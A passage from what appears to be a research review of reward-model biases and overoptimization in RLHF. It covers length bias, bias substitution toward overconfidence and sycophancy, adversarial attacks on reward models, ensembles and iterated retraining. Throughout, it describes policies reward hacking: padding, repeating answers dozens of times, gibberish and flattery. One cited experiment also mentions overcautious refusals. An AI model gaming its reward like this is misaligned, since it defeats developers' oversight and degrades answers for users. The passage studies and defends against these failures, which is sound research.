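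Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a policy may move a KL divergence of K from the reference policy, and the reward model has learned from M comparisons, the best possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min( log M, K ).

Increasing K beyond about log M can't raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify the best of the remaining responses. Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the limit slowly. In the simplest version of the bound, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by about 38%.

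To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The square root of log M fitted the peak gold score very well (R² = 0.992), but log M fitted it almost as well (0.990), so the experiment mainly shows that gains grow very slowly with data. As in Gao and colleagues' work, the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Biases that human annotators share don't average out with more labels, so real preference data could do worse than the rule suggests.

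### How much of the gain came from length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain was due to length, using policies with 7 billion parameters. They sorted responses from before and after PPO into 20-token length groups and compared scores within each group, so that a shift to longer responses couldn't explain an improvement. In a second experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. The table gives the results for WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD (conversations with machine-generated preferences). Win rates are against the starting policy.

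| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reward gain within length groups | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same share with β three times as large | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
| Win rate, learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came from writing longer responses. The estimate that only 2% came from anything else is fragile, because response lengths before and after PPO barely overlapped, so few groups of similar-length responses contained both. The runs with a larger β are better evidence on WebGPT because their policies stayed closer to the original length. The larger β reduced the total gain there from 0.82 to 0.20 points, but most of the gain still came from length. Across the three datasets, the larger β changed length's share of the gain much less than it changed the total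 gain on WebGPT. This roughly fits the idea that β affects how far a policy moves more than the direction it moves in.

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward models. AI judges decided the comparisons and may favor long answers, but that isn't the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight responses from the starting policy averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach its target length with more description. The covariance formula similarly implies that a reward for length alone will also raise informativeness if longer responses from the reference policy tend to be more informative.

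Even a weak length bias in a reward model can change a policy's responses substantially. After Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack Exchange data by length, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.55 to −0.09, which most audits would count as a success. PPO then cut the average response from 203 tokens to 148, probably because a slight preference for short answers remained. This did no obvious harm, as judges preferred the shorter responses to those of the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62, and responses still grew from 59 tokens to 82.

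### A frozen critic as the reward

The clearest recent evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check each answer. PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a partly written response. *Unlocking the Critic* trained a critic on about 563,000 solutions that a program had marked right or wrong. It then froze the critic and used its prediction at the end of each response as the only reward for further training of a 4-billion-parameter model, with no KL penalty.

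This critic was very good as a classifier. It scored a correct response above an incorrect one in about 96% of pairs, partly by recognizing which problems were hard, and in 84% of pairs when both responses were attempts at the same problem. But it preferred short responses. Most of this preference was justified, since accuracy fell from 92% among the shortest tenth of responses to 14% among those that reached the length limit. The rest was bias, because even among correct responses, the average score fell from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for the longest that finished.

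To separate the two, the researchers estimated how length affects the score among responses of equal correctness. They divided responses into ten groups by length. In each group, they calculated how far the correct responses' average score was from the average for all correct responses, did the same for the incorrect ones, and took the mean of the two differences. If short correct responses score 0.07 above the average for correct responses, and short incorrect ones score 0.12 above the average for incorrect responses, the correction subtracts 0.095 from every short response. Correct and incorrect responses of the same length get the same adjustment, so the correction doesn't penalize long responses just for being wrong more often.

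The correction was imperfect. Among correct responses, the correlation between length and score went from −0.58 to −0.26. Among incorrect ones, it went from −0.32 to +0.22, so longer wrong answers now tended to score higher than shorter ones.

Four runs used the score directly as the reward and applied a version of this correction at different strengths. Strength here means the spread of the correction among responses to one problem, relative to the score gap between right and wrong responses. The starting policy scored 21.2% on AIME 2026, the set of 30 competition problems used to measure accuracy.

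| Strength of correction | Change in response length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Without a correction, the policy shortened its responses. With the full correction curve (56%), it lengthened them until 97% reached the length limit. With intermediate corrections, response length changed less. Some of the difference in length may be due to training time, since the runs lasted from 87 to 257 steps. With so few problems, a gap of two or three points means little, but the best run's fall from 29.2% to 16.2% is large, and three of the four runs ended below their starting point.

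The researchers had tried to remove the length bias from the score that the full-correction run started with, but responses in that run still lengthened the most. One likely reason is that they had fitted the correction only to finished responses. It added as much as 0.129 points to the longest of these, and responses that hit the length limit probably got the same bonus. The policy filled the extra space by repeating itself, and by step 250 an average response stated its answer 68 times, up from fewer than two at the start.

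The critic's ranking gave little warning, even on the policy's own responses. In the 34% run, the critic separated right from wrong answers as well at the end as at the beginning, while AIME accuracy fell from 25.4% to 19.6%. In the 56% run, the share of pairs it ranked correctly fell only from 96.8% to 93.2%. As in the worked example, a reward model can keep ranking responses well while the policy moves in a direction that lowers quality.

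Testing the critic on existing responses overstated its reliability even more when responses were limited to 1,024 tokens. When the researchers cut existing long responses to that length, 88% of those the critic accepted were correct in their full versions, but when the policy had to write within the limit, only 21% of the accepted responses were correct.

### Thresholding the score

The researchers then replaced the corrected score with a reward of 1 if the score was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. They used 512 responses to set the threshold so that the share accepted matched the share that was correct, and these decisions agreed with the answer checker 93.4% of the time. Once a response passes the threshold, making it longer or shorter can't increase its reward.

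In the worked example, a threshold removes the turning point. Suppose the reward is 1 for the half of responses with the highest scores under b = 0.3, and 0 for the rest. As β shrinks, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to the accepted half. Its average quality rises by at most 0.59, and the average of length² doesn't change, because lengths are equally extreme in the accepted and rejected halves. True value therefore rises toward 0.59 without later falling. The original score allowed a larger gain, 0.69, but only if optimization stopped at the right point. A threshold that is too strict can still reduce true value. If only one response in 100,000 passed, the accepted responses would be so long that true value would fall by about 0.5.

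The mathematics experiment shows the same trade of a higher peak for stability. Over three runs of 310 to 378 steps, average response length stayed within 13% of its starting value. Peak AIME accuracy averaged 25.7%, compared with 25.0% for PPO rewarded by the answer checker, and final accuracy averaged 21.2%, compared with 21.7%. On a separate evaluation over four benchmarks, one of the thresholded runs scored 41.1% and ordinary PPO scored 41.8%. The starting policy had already scored 40.0%, so neither method improved on it by much, and these results are better evidence of stability than of learning.

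A threshold alone leaves some incentive to change length, because a response just below it can still pass by doing so. In an earlier run with a threshold but no length correction, responses shortened by 20% in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points. Even with both the threshold and the length correction, the policy learned to exploit some of the critic's mistakes. The share of responses that earned the reward started up to one point above the share that was correct, and by step 300 the gap had grown to about 5 points.

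It is unclear how well this would work for an ordinary reward model. The critic was trained on checked answers, but preference data have no groups of equally correct responses from which to estimate the length effect. A threshold also discards differences in quality among the accepted responses, which matters more for an essay than for a numerical answer. And because comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't determine the constant added to all of that prompt's scores, a single threshold could accept nearly every response to one prompt and none to another. A developer would have to set the threshold separately for each prompt, for instance at the median score of several responses from the reference policy.

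## Does removing one bias push the policy onto another?

If a developer stops a reward model from favoring long responses, the policy may become overconfident or flattering instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. To detect it, they compare a policy trained on the corrected score with one trained on the original score. Substitution has occurred if the correction changes another undesired feature of the policy's responses and true quality doesn't improve. If true quality falls and no other undesired feature changes, they call the result overcorrection.

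Taken literally, this definition includes corrections that also happen to shrink the other bias. The worrying case is when the other bias grows.

### How one bias can hold back another

Surface features such as length, confidence and agreement with the user are correlated with one another, and each carries some information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this lets a policy substitute one feature for another, because a reward model learns to reward several of them and correcting for one leaves the others in place. The mean-shift formula, which multiplies the reward model's weights by the covariances among the reference policy's responses, shows when this substitution makes matters worse.

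Suppose a reward model gives length a weight of 0.6 and stated confidence a weight of 0.4, with β equal to 1 and each feature having a standard deviation of 1. Responses can be too long or too short, and too confident or too hesitant, so assume true value falls by the square of each feature's average shift. The table shows what happens when a developer removes the weight on length but keeps the weight on confidence.

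| Correlation between length and confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence | Loss of true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.4 → −0.2 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.17 → 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.6 → 0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.52 → 0.16 |
| +0.5 | 0.8 → 0.2 | 0.7 → 0.4 | 1.13 → 0.20 |

In the first row, longer responses tend to be less confident, perhaps because they contain more hedges, so the reward for length had been limiting how much confidence rose. Removing that reward makes confidence rise four times as much, and the policy ends up slightly worse than before, even though its reward model has one fewer bias. In the last row, the same correction reduces both biases.

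When the features are uncorrelated and β is fixed, correcting for length has no effect on confidence, so optimization pressure isn't a fixed amount that has to go somewhere. Correcting for length does affect confidence if the developer instead trains until the policy reaches a set KL divergence. For example, if quality has a weight of 1 and nothing is correlated, removing the reward for length means less of the allowed movement goes into length, and confidence and quality both move 14% further.

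### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Each prompt got four responses of up to 256 tokens, β was 0.02, and training ran for 600 steps. The reward was

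reward model score − λ · (number of tokens / 100),

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs at each setting. At λ = 8, a 200-token response loses 16 points.

To measure confidence, they asked each policy 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was correct. An AI judge marked the answers. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a correct answer came with a higher stated probability than a wrong one, so 0.5 means the stated confidence is uninformative. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last row measures sycophancy as the share of correct answers that the policy replaced with wrong ones after a user pushed back.

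| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training without a penalty barely changed confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline. Neither MMLU accuracy nor sycophancy changed significantly. Lamparth and colleagues use TriviaQA accuracy to measure true quality and conclude that the policy replaced length bias with overconfidence, a harmful case of bias substitution.

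### Was it substitution?

Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between the policy's average stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. This could be overcorrection accompanied by a small change in confidence.

The strongest penalty, λ = 8, also overcorrected for length. It made responses 22 tokens shorter than the original model's, and the large drop in accuracy came at this setting. At λ = 4, responses were about as long as before training, and the 4-point drop in accuracy was within the noise. Training without a penalty had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, although the 256-token cap may have limited their growth. Fein and colleagues had also found that this reward model was one of those that scored padded answers too low even without a penalty.

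A penalty also differs from a debiased reward model because it lowers the reward by the same amount for every token, whether the token is padding or useful detail. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying corrections of different strengths. If a weaker correction improves true quality, the full one was just too strong. If none does, the correction is removing something useful. Three settings are too few to distinguish these cases.

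The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Using 1,000 questions would explain an error of only about 3 points, so the four runs must have differed widely.

To explain the drop, Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that reward models give higher scores to confident wording and lower scores to hedged answers, even correct ones. A policy under a length penalty could then increase its reward by removing hedges. But a length penalty would also remove hedges and reasoning that had no effect on the reward model's score, because they take up tokens. Lost reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the trivia test requires only an answer and a probability.

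Refusals or badly formatted answers could also have lowered accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure refusals and think they are an unlikely cause, but their results leave the question open. At λ = 8, they report a calibration error of 0.41, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. That error should be at least as large as the overall gap, which is 0.43. Perhaps some answers had no usable probability and counted toward accuracy but not toward calibration.

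A further experiment could separate the first two explanations. The developer would remove the preference for confident wording from the reward model, then train policies on it with and without the length penalty. If the penalty did as much damage as before, brevity itself would be the cause. If most of the damage disappeared, the reward for confidence must have contributed. A rise in confidence alone can't settle this, because in the linear example a length penalty moves confidence by the same amount whether or not the reward model gives confidence any weight. The developer should also compare policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, because moving further from it could by itself damage factual recall.

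Some evidence suggests that this policy had other biases to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues describe an independent audit that found the same reward model rewards triple spaces between words, invented quotations and made-up supporting details. The audit didn't test confidence. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an earlier PPO experiment with a length penalty, in which the remaining problem was overcautious refusals, nearly the opposite of overconfidence. The earlier researchers didn't compare these refusals with those of an unpenalized policy.

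### Length and sycophancy

A length correction could also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, so a response that endorses the poster is probably sycophantic. After adjusting for the model and the post, endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), perhaps because disagreement takes more explaining.

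If a policy's own shorter responses also tend to endorse more, a length penalty will favor endorsement. The data don't quite show that they do. Each model answered a post at most once, so the analysis compares responses by different models or to different posts, while policy training depends on how length and endorsement vary among one model's responses to the same prompt. The models' separate verdicts on who was at fault had no reliable association with response length.

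In the GRPO experiment, the length penalty didn't significantly increase sycophancy. But the test measured whether the policy gave in to pushback, not whether it endorsed someone's conduct, and the original model already gave in so often that there was little room for an increase. In some settings, correcting one bias could help with both. Lamparth and colleagues cite another study in which a policy optimized to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also showed more of the other.

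### The same problem in classifiers

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. They built a dataset called UrbanCars to test whether classifiers can tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each image also has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training data, each of these cues matches the type of car 95% of the time. They measured separately how much accuracy fell when the background, the object, or both were misleading. Many methods that reduced reliance on one cue increased reliance on the other.

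Whether correcting one bias appears to strengthen another can depend on the measure, as Li and colleagues' results on ordinary photographs show. Many training photographs of cartons contained a watermark, so classifiers learned to associate watermarks with cartons. When Li and colleagues added a watermark to every test image, accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points for an ordinary network and by 52 points for a network trained on restyled images to reduce its reliance on texture. By this measure, correcting for texture strengthened the watermark shortcut. But the watermark reduced overall accuracy by 17.3 points in the network trained on restyled images and 26.7 points in the ordinary one, which suggests the opposite.

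Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear classifier that adds up evidence from the real object and from each shortcut. Suppose the car itself contributes 1 point toward the right answer, and the background and the second object each contribute 2 points for or against it. When only the second object is misleading, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the classifier is right. If training removes reliance on the background, the total becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the classifier is wrong. Its weight on the second object hasn't changed, but the background, which happened to favor the right answer, no longer offsets it.

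When both cues are misleading, the total improves from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy over all combinations of misleading cues) never falls as training removes more shortcuts. An experiment on bird photographs, with the background and a watermark as the biasing features, gave the same pattern. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Shortcuts removed | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
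|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 91.9 | 66.5 |
| Background | 93.5 | – | 93.4 |
| Watermark | – | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

Removing either shortcut did some damage where the other was misleading, but the worst group improved greatly.

In the first row of the earlier policy example, one bias had also been offsetting another. But there the average true value fell, and Alavi's guarantee doesn't apply to a policy. A policy produces more responses with whatever feature still earns reward, whereas an image classifier that relies on cows doesn't add cows to its test images. The remaining bias can therefore matter more for a policy, even if the reward model relies on it no more than before.

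### Biases that remain in current reward models

A policy can shift to another bias only if the reward model has one, and current reward models have several. Fein and colleagues tested the same five reward models for biases other than length. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred wrong answers stated directly to the same answers with a hedge. Their preferences also depended on the order of the answer options, and their scores correlated weakly, at about 0.1 on average, with how typical a response was of a particular language model's style.

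The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model could answer correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored agreement in 24% to 63% of cases. The four newer models did so less often than the older DeBERTa model, but one of them still favored agreement in 58% of cases.

Fein and colleagues' length correction also worked for hedging, once they had computed the direction to remove from hedged and direct answers. The corrected models still preferred direct answers on questions they could answer correctly, but preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong. This is close to ideal, and would give a policy less incentive to drop its hedges.

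But the right strength varies by model. Fein and colleagues also attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for higher confidence and its ability to answer the question. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model. In the Skywork model from the length-penalty experiment, complete removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged. That model's preference for confidence was apparently mixed with useful information about correctness.

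Fein and colleagues couldn't use the method to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other problem. They suggest that biases like sycophancy are hard to remove because they are entangled with quality and with one another. A policy could therefore still exploit sycophancy after a developer uses the method to correct for length and hedging.

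They also used the length correction to choose the best of 64 responses to each prompt. This improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models and raised average accuracy on school mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%. They didn't report whether the chosen responses were more confident or more sycophantic.

### Treating many biases at once

If a developer removed the weights on both length and confidence in the linear example, optimizing the policy would change neither feature. Correcting several biases together therefore seems like the natural way to prevent substitution, provided that the list of biases is complete.

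The same problem can occur with many biases when the list of biases to remove is incomplete. Alavi trained image classifiers on data with eight shortcuts and removed only four. On test images where only the other four could mislead, accuracy fell by 42.4 points, and it did not improve for any of the 15 combinations of misleading cues. Removing all eight raised worst-group accuracy to about 70%.

Alavi also ran a small test on NLI, training a classifier on MNLI with 12 kinds of rewritten examples. Accuracy on HANS rose from 59.0% to 64.7%. Methods that selected which kinds of rewrites to use reached at most 62.8%, so choosing among the biases did not help. The gain was modest, and HANS tests only for the overlap shortcut.

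For reward models, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a joint correction called PRISM, which has no connection to the dataset of that name. They measure the length and vocabulary of each response, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy. The training loss is

−log σ( score difference − λ₁ · similarity ) + λ₂ · (sum of squared correlations).

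"Similarity" is close to 1 when the two responses have similar surface features, so the first term gives such pairs slightly more influence. The effect is tiny because λ₁ is never above 0.1. For a pair with equal scores, the term raises the gradient from 0.50 to 0.52 at most. The second term penalizes correlations between the score and each feature, much as ODIN does for length, and probably accounts for most of the method's effect.

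The list of features also includes creativity and helpfulness. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the loss penalizes a reward model for giving higher scores to more helpful responses. λ₂ is small, which may have limited the damage, but a long list of biases can easily come to include qualities that deserve reward.

On RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8%, compared with 87.0% for the next best method. On RM-Bench, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, and its average accuracy of 71.0% was the highest in the comparison. But it scored 90.6% on the Easy split and 46.9% on Hard, where the wrong response has the more attractive style. Eight of the 12 other reward models had a smaller gap between the two splits. Style therefore still affected which response won despite the near-zero correlations, as it did with ODIN despite its near-zero correlation with length.

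Ye and colleagues trained policies with DPO and also used the reward model to choose the best of eight responses. They report higher win rates against GPT-4 and moderate response lengths. However, they measured tone and sycophancy only on RM-Bench's fixed responses, not on the policies' responses. Their claim that PRISM reduces policies' reliance on shortcuts therefore has direct support only for length.

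Ng and colleagues train a network to split its representation of a text into a part that depends on a known biasing feature and a part that doesn't, then train the reward model on the second part alone. This avoids having to penalize correlations one by one. They prove that the second part can be recovered if the biasing feature affects the first part strongly enough. However, the method discards everything that depends on the biasing feature. When that feature is length, the discarded part may include useful detail.

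A second theorem covers biases that nobody has identified. It assumes that annotators have different biases and keeps only what they all value. This would remove one annotator's fondness for bullet points, but if every annotator prefers long answers, that preference would remain. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their experiments cover only cases where the biasing feature is known.

Those experiments tested two artificial biases, each with its own reward model. In the first, the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied correct answers during training, and the researchers varied how often it did so in testing. The debiased model's lowest accuracy across these tests was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. In the second, positive shoe reviews mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size. The lowest accuracies were 60% for the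 debiased model, 31% for the ordinary one and 49% for random scores. The method clearly reduced each bias, but its accuracy was still low. Ng and colleagues didn't correct both biases in the same reward model, check whether correcting one strengthened the other, or train a policy.

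## What can be done when the policy keeps finding what debiasing left?

One option is to keep looking for the remaining errors and training on them. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to write examples that the current NLI classifier would get wrong, added the examples to its training data, and had workers write new examples to fool the retrained classifier.

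### Writing examples against a classifier

Each worker got a premise and a label, and wrote a hypothesis that fit the label but might fool the classifier. The worker saw the classifier's probabilities after every attempt, and could try five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. At least two other people checked the label of each example that fooled the classifier. The first round targeted a BERT classifier trained on SNLI and MNLI. The second and third rounds targeted groups of RoBERTa classifiers that were also trained on examples from the earlier rounds.

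Confirmed errors made up 18.3% of the examples in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. Much of the early drop may come from the switch to RoBERTa, a stronger model. A fairer comparison is between the last two rounds on premises from Wikipedia, where the rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9%. So 45,000 new training examples made the classifier a little harder to fool.

The table shows how RoBERTa's accuracy, in percent, changed with each round of data. Each test set contains only confirmed errors from its round, and random guessing scores 33%.

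| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing NLI data | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Plus round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| Plus all three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

In rounds 2 and 3, training on a round's data more than doubled accuracy on that round's test without lowering accuracy on MNLI. But the workers then found new errors, and accuracy on the next test was again about 20%. Some of these errors were specific to RoBERTa. BERT, usually the weaker model, scored 33.4% on the third test before either model had trained on that round's data.

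Nie and colleagues found that adding the adversarial data hardly changed RoBERTa's accuracy on tests for the two classic NLI biases, word overlap and negation. It did raise accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and workers had often used numbers to fool the classifier. The adversarial data also contained biases. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on the second adversarial test set and 42.8% on the third, only a few points below the full classifier.

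Classifiers meet fixed shifts in their data when they are tested on challenge sets like HANS, but not when people write examples against them. Those examples depend on the classifier's current weaknesses, much as a policy's responses depend on the reward model's. People search far more slowly than a policy does, though. In the later rounds, a worker typically took about three minutes to find a confirmed error. The workers also earned a bonus only if other people agreed that the classifier was wrong, whereas a policy gains from any high score, deserved or not.

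### Training a policy to attack the reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replaced the human writers with a language model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models: the target, r₁, and a second one, r₂, which may differ from it only in the order of its training data. After putting both on the same scale, they train an adversarial policy to maximize

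r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y),

as long as r₁ scores the response above the starting model's average for that prompt. Responses that miss this threshold always earn less than those that pass. λ is between 8 and 12, so the policy looks for responses that the target scores well and the other reward model scores very badly. Both parts matter. With λ set to 1, the share of successful attacks in a simulation fell from 93% to 16%, and without the threshold it fell to zero.

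Bukharin and colleagues kept the responses on which the two reward models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each one with a better-than-average response from the starting model and labeled the adversarial response as the worse of the two. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

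Adv-RM needs no new human labels, but it assumes that a response is bad if the two reward models disagree strongly about it. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption in a simulation where a larger reward model supplied the true score. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the true score among adversarial responses but only −0.05 among ordinary ones, so moderate disagreement barely predicts quality.

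They also attacked three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse response in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs they saw. When the attack was an ordinary policy trained for too long, the figures were between 18% and 24%. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third to text without punctuation. A developer probably would not have listed these flaws as biases to correct.

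However, the attack may miss milder biases. Bukharin and colleagues note that the over-trained ordinary policies often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Both reward models may well score that formatting higher, in which case Adv-RM does not reward the policy for finding it. If each model gives one extra point to long responses and λ = 10, a long response gains one point from the target and loses ten from the other model, so the adversarial policy learns to avoid the bias it should expose.

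There is good evidence from policy training that Adv-RM helps. Bukharin and colleagues trained new policies from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had other models judge their responses to 128 held-out prompts. With Adv-RM, the policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. They were also more stable than policies trained with RRM, which adds responses written for other prompts. In the simulation, the best true score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that the score began to decline later. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so these benefits would have been barely visible there.

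The method took about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

### Ensembles and shared errors

Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, have long had the same blind spot as Adv-RM. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) proposed them as a defense against a policy that exploits the errors of a single reward model. A developer can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when the members disagree, all without new labels.

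*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal et al., 2023) tested ensembles of reward models both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among sampled responses. Optimizing against one reward model could fail to raise the score from another trained on the same data, which suggests that many errors are specific to one model. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, and they worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. But some kinds of reward hacking survived because every member made similar errors.

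Suppose five reward models give length an average weight of 0.3 when the correct weight is zero, and their individual weights vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging the five scores reduces the random variation to about 0.04 but leaves the weight of 0.3. If the developer also subtracts one standard deviation of the five scores, a response loses 0.1 points for each unit of extra length, which lowers the weight to about 0.2. If the five weights were identical, length would add no variation to the scores, and the penalty would not reduce the reward for length.

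*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward on the base model's responses, the gains from optimizing against it carry over to the true reward. It also derives how fast an ensemble's average converges as members are added, assuming they are drawn from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. But the average converges to whatever the runs have in common, including a length bias if they all learned one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (August 2026) makes the same point about disagreement between judges, which can reveal errors specific to one judge but not an error they all share. Adding more judges with correlated errors provides little new information.

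Cost also limits how diverse an ensemble can be. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper ensembles that give one network several output heads or average the parameters of several reward models into one. Members that share most of a network probably share more of its errors. Pretraining each member separately gives more diversity, but few developers can afford it.

Adv-RM rewards its adversarial policy for finding responses on which two reward models disagree, so it selects for errors that the two models don't share. Attacks on one of the three large models transferred only weakly to the others, and attacks on the other two did not transfer to each other. Because of that selection, these results don't establish that different reward models have different errors in general.

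### Retraining on the policy's latest responses

A developer needs information from outside the reward models to correct an error they all share. The obvious source is new human judgements of the responses the policy now writes.

In iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons between the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model, optimize a policy against it and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the better one in place of people. They then trained a much smaller reward model on these labels and used PPO to optimize a policy against it for 6,000 steps.

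In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance, provided that each new policy started again from the reference policy. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

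Part of the gain from combining rounds comes from having more data. But Wolf and colleagues also prevented the collapse when they kept only the newest 1,000 comparisons. The number of comparisons and the starting policy were the same as in round one, so the improvement must have come from the responses themselves. The reward model learned something from comparisons between an optimized policy's responses that it had not learned from comparisons between ordinary responses.

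Restarting the policy each round was important. When each policy continued from the last one, it kept the faults it had learned, and the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Combining the reward models from different rounds helped less than combining their data. With the smallest reward model, averaging the models from all rounds did no better than using the newest one alone, though with a larger model it came close to the results from combined data.

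Wolf and colleagues describe the goal of repeated retraining as a "performatively stable" reward model, one that stays the same when developers retrain it on the responses of a policy optimized against it. A known theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses. Policy optimization can easily violate this condition. In the worked example with Gaussian features, length has a variance of 9, so changing its weight by 0.1 moves the average length by 0.9 units when the KL coefficient β is 1, and by 9 units when β is 0.1. A stronger KL penalty should therefore make repeated retraining more stable, as well as limit the damage in each round.

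This approach can detect more kinds of bias than the others discussed here, because it can detect any bias that the policy exploits and the annotators notice. It also needs the most labels, since people must judge new responses in every round. But it can't correct a bias that the annotators share. If they prefer long answers for no good reason, the policy will write longer ones and the annotators will approve them, so the new labels will contain the same bias.

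### Measuring shortcuts during training

A cheaper option is to look for the reward model's weaknesses while it trains. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, do this by checking how much each comparison depends on surface features. Before training, they use simple rules to make several plainer versions of the preferred response, for example by removing Markdown, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. During training, they repeatedly measure the reward model's lead for the preferred response over the rejected one, and how far that lead changes when a plainer version takes the preferred response's place. The weight of the comparison in the loss is then

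weight = max( 0.1, 1 − average change in lead − penalty for reversals ).

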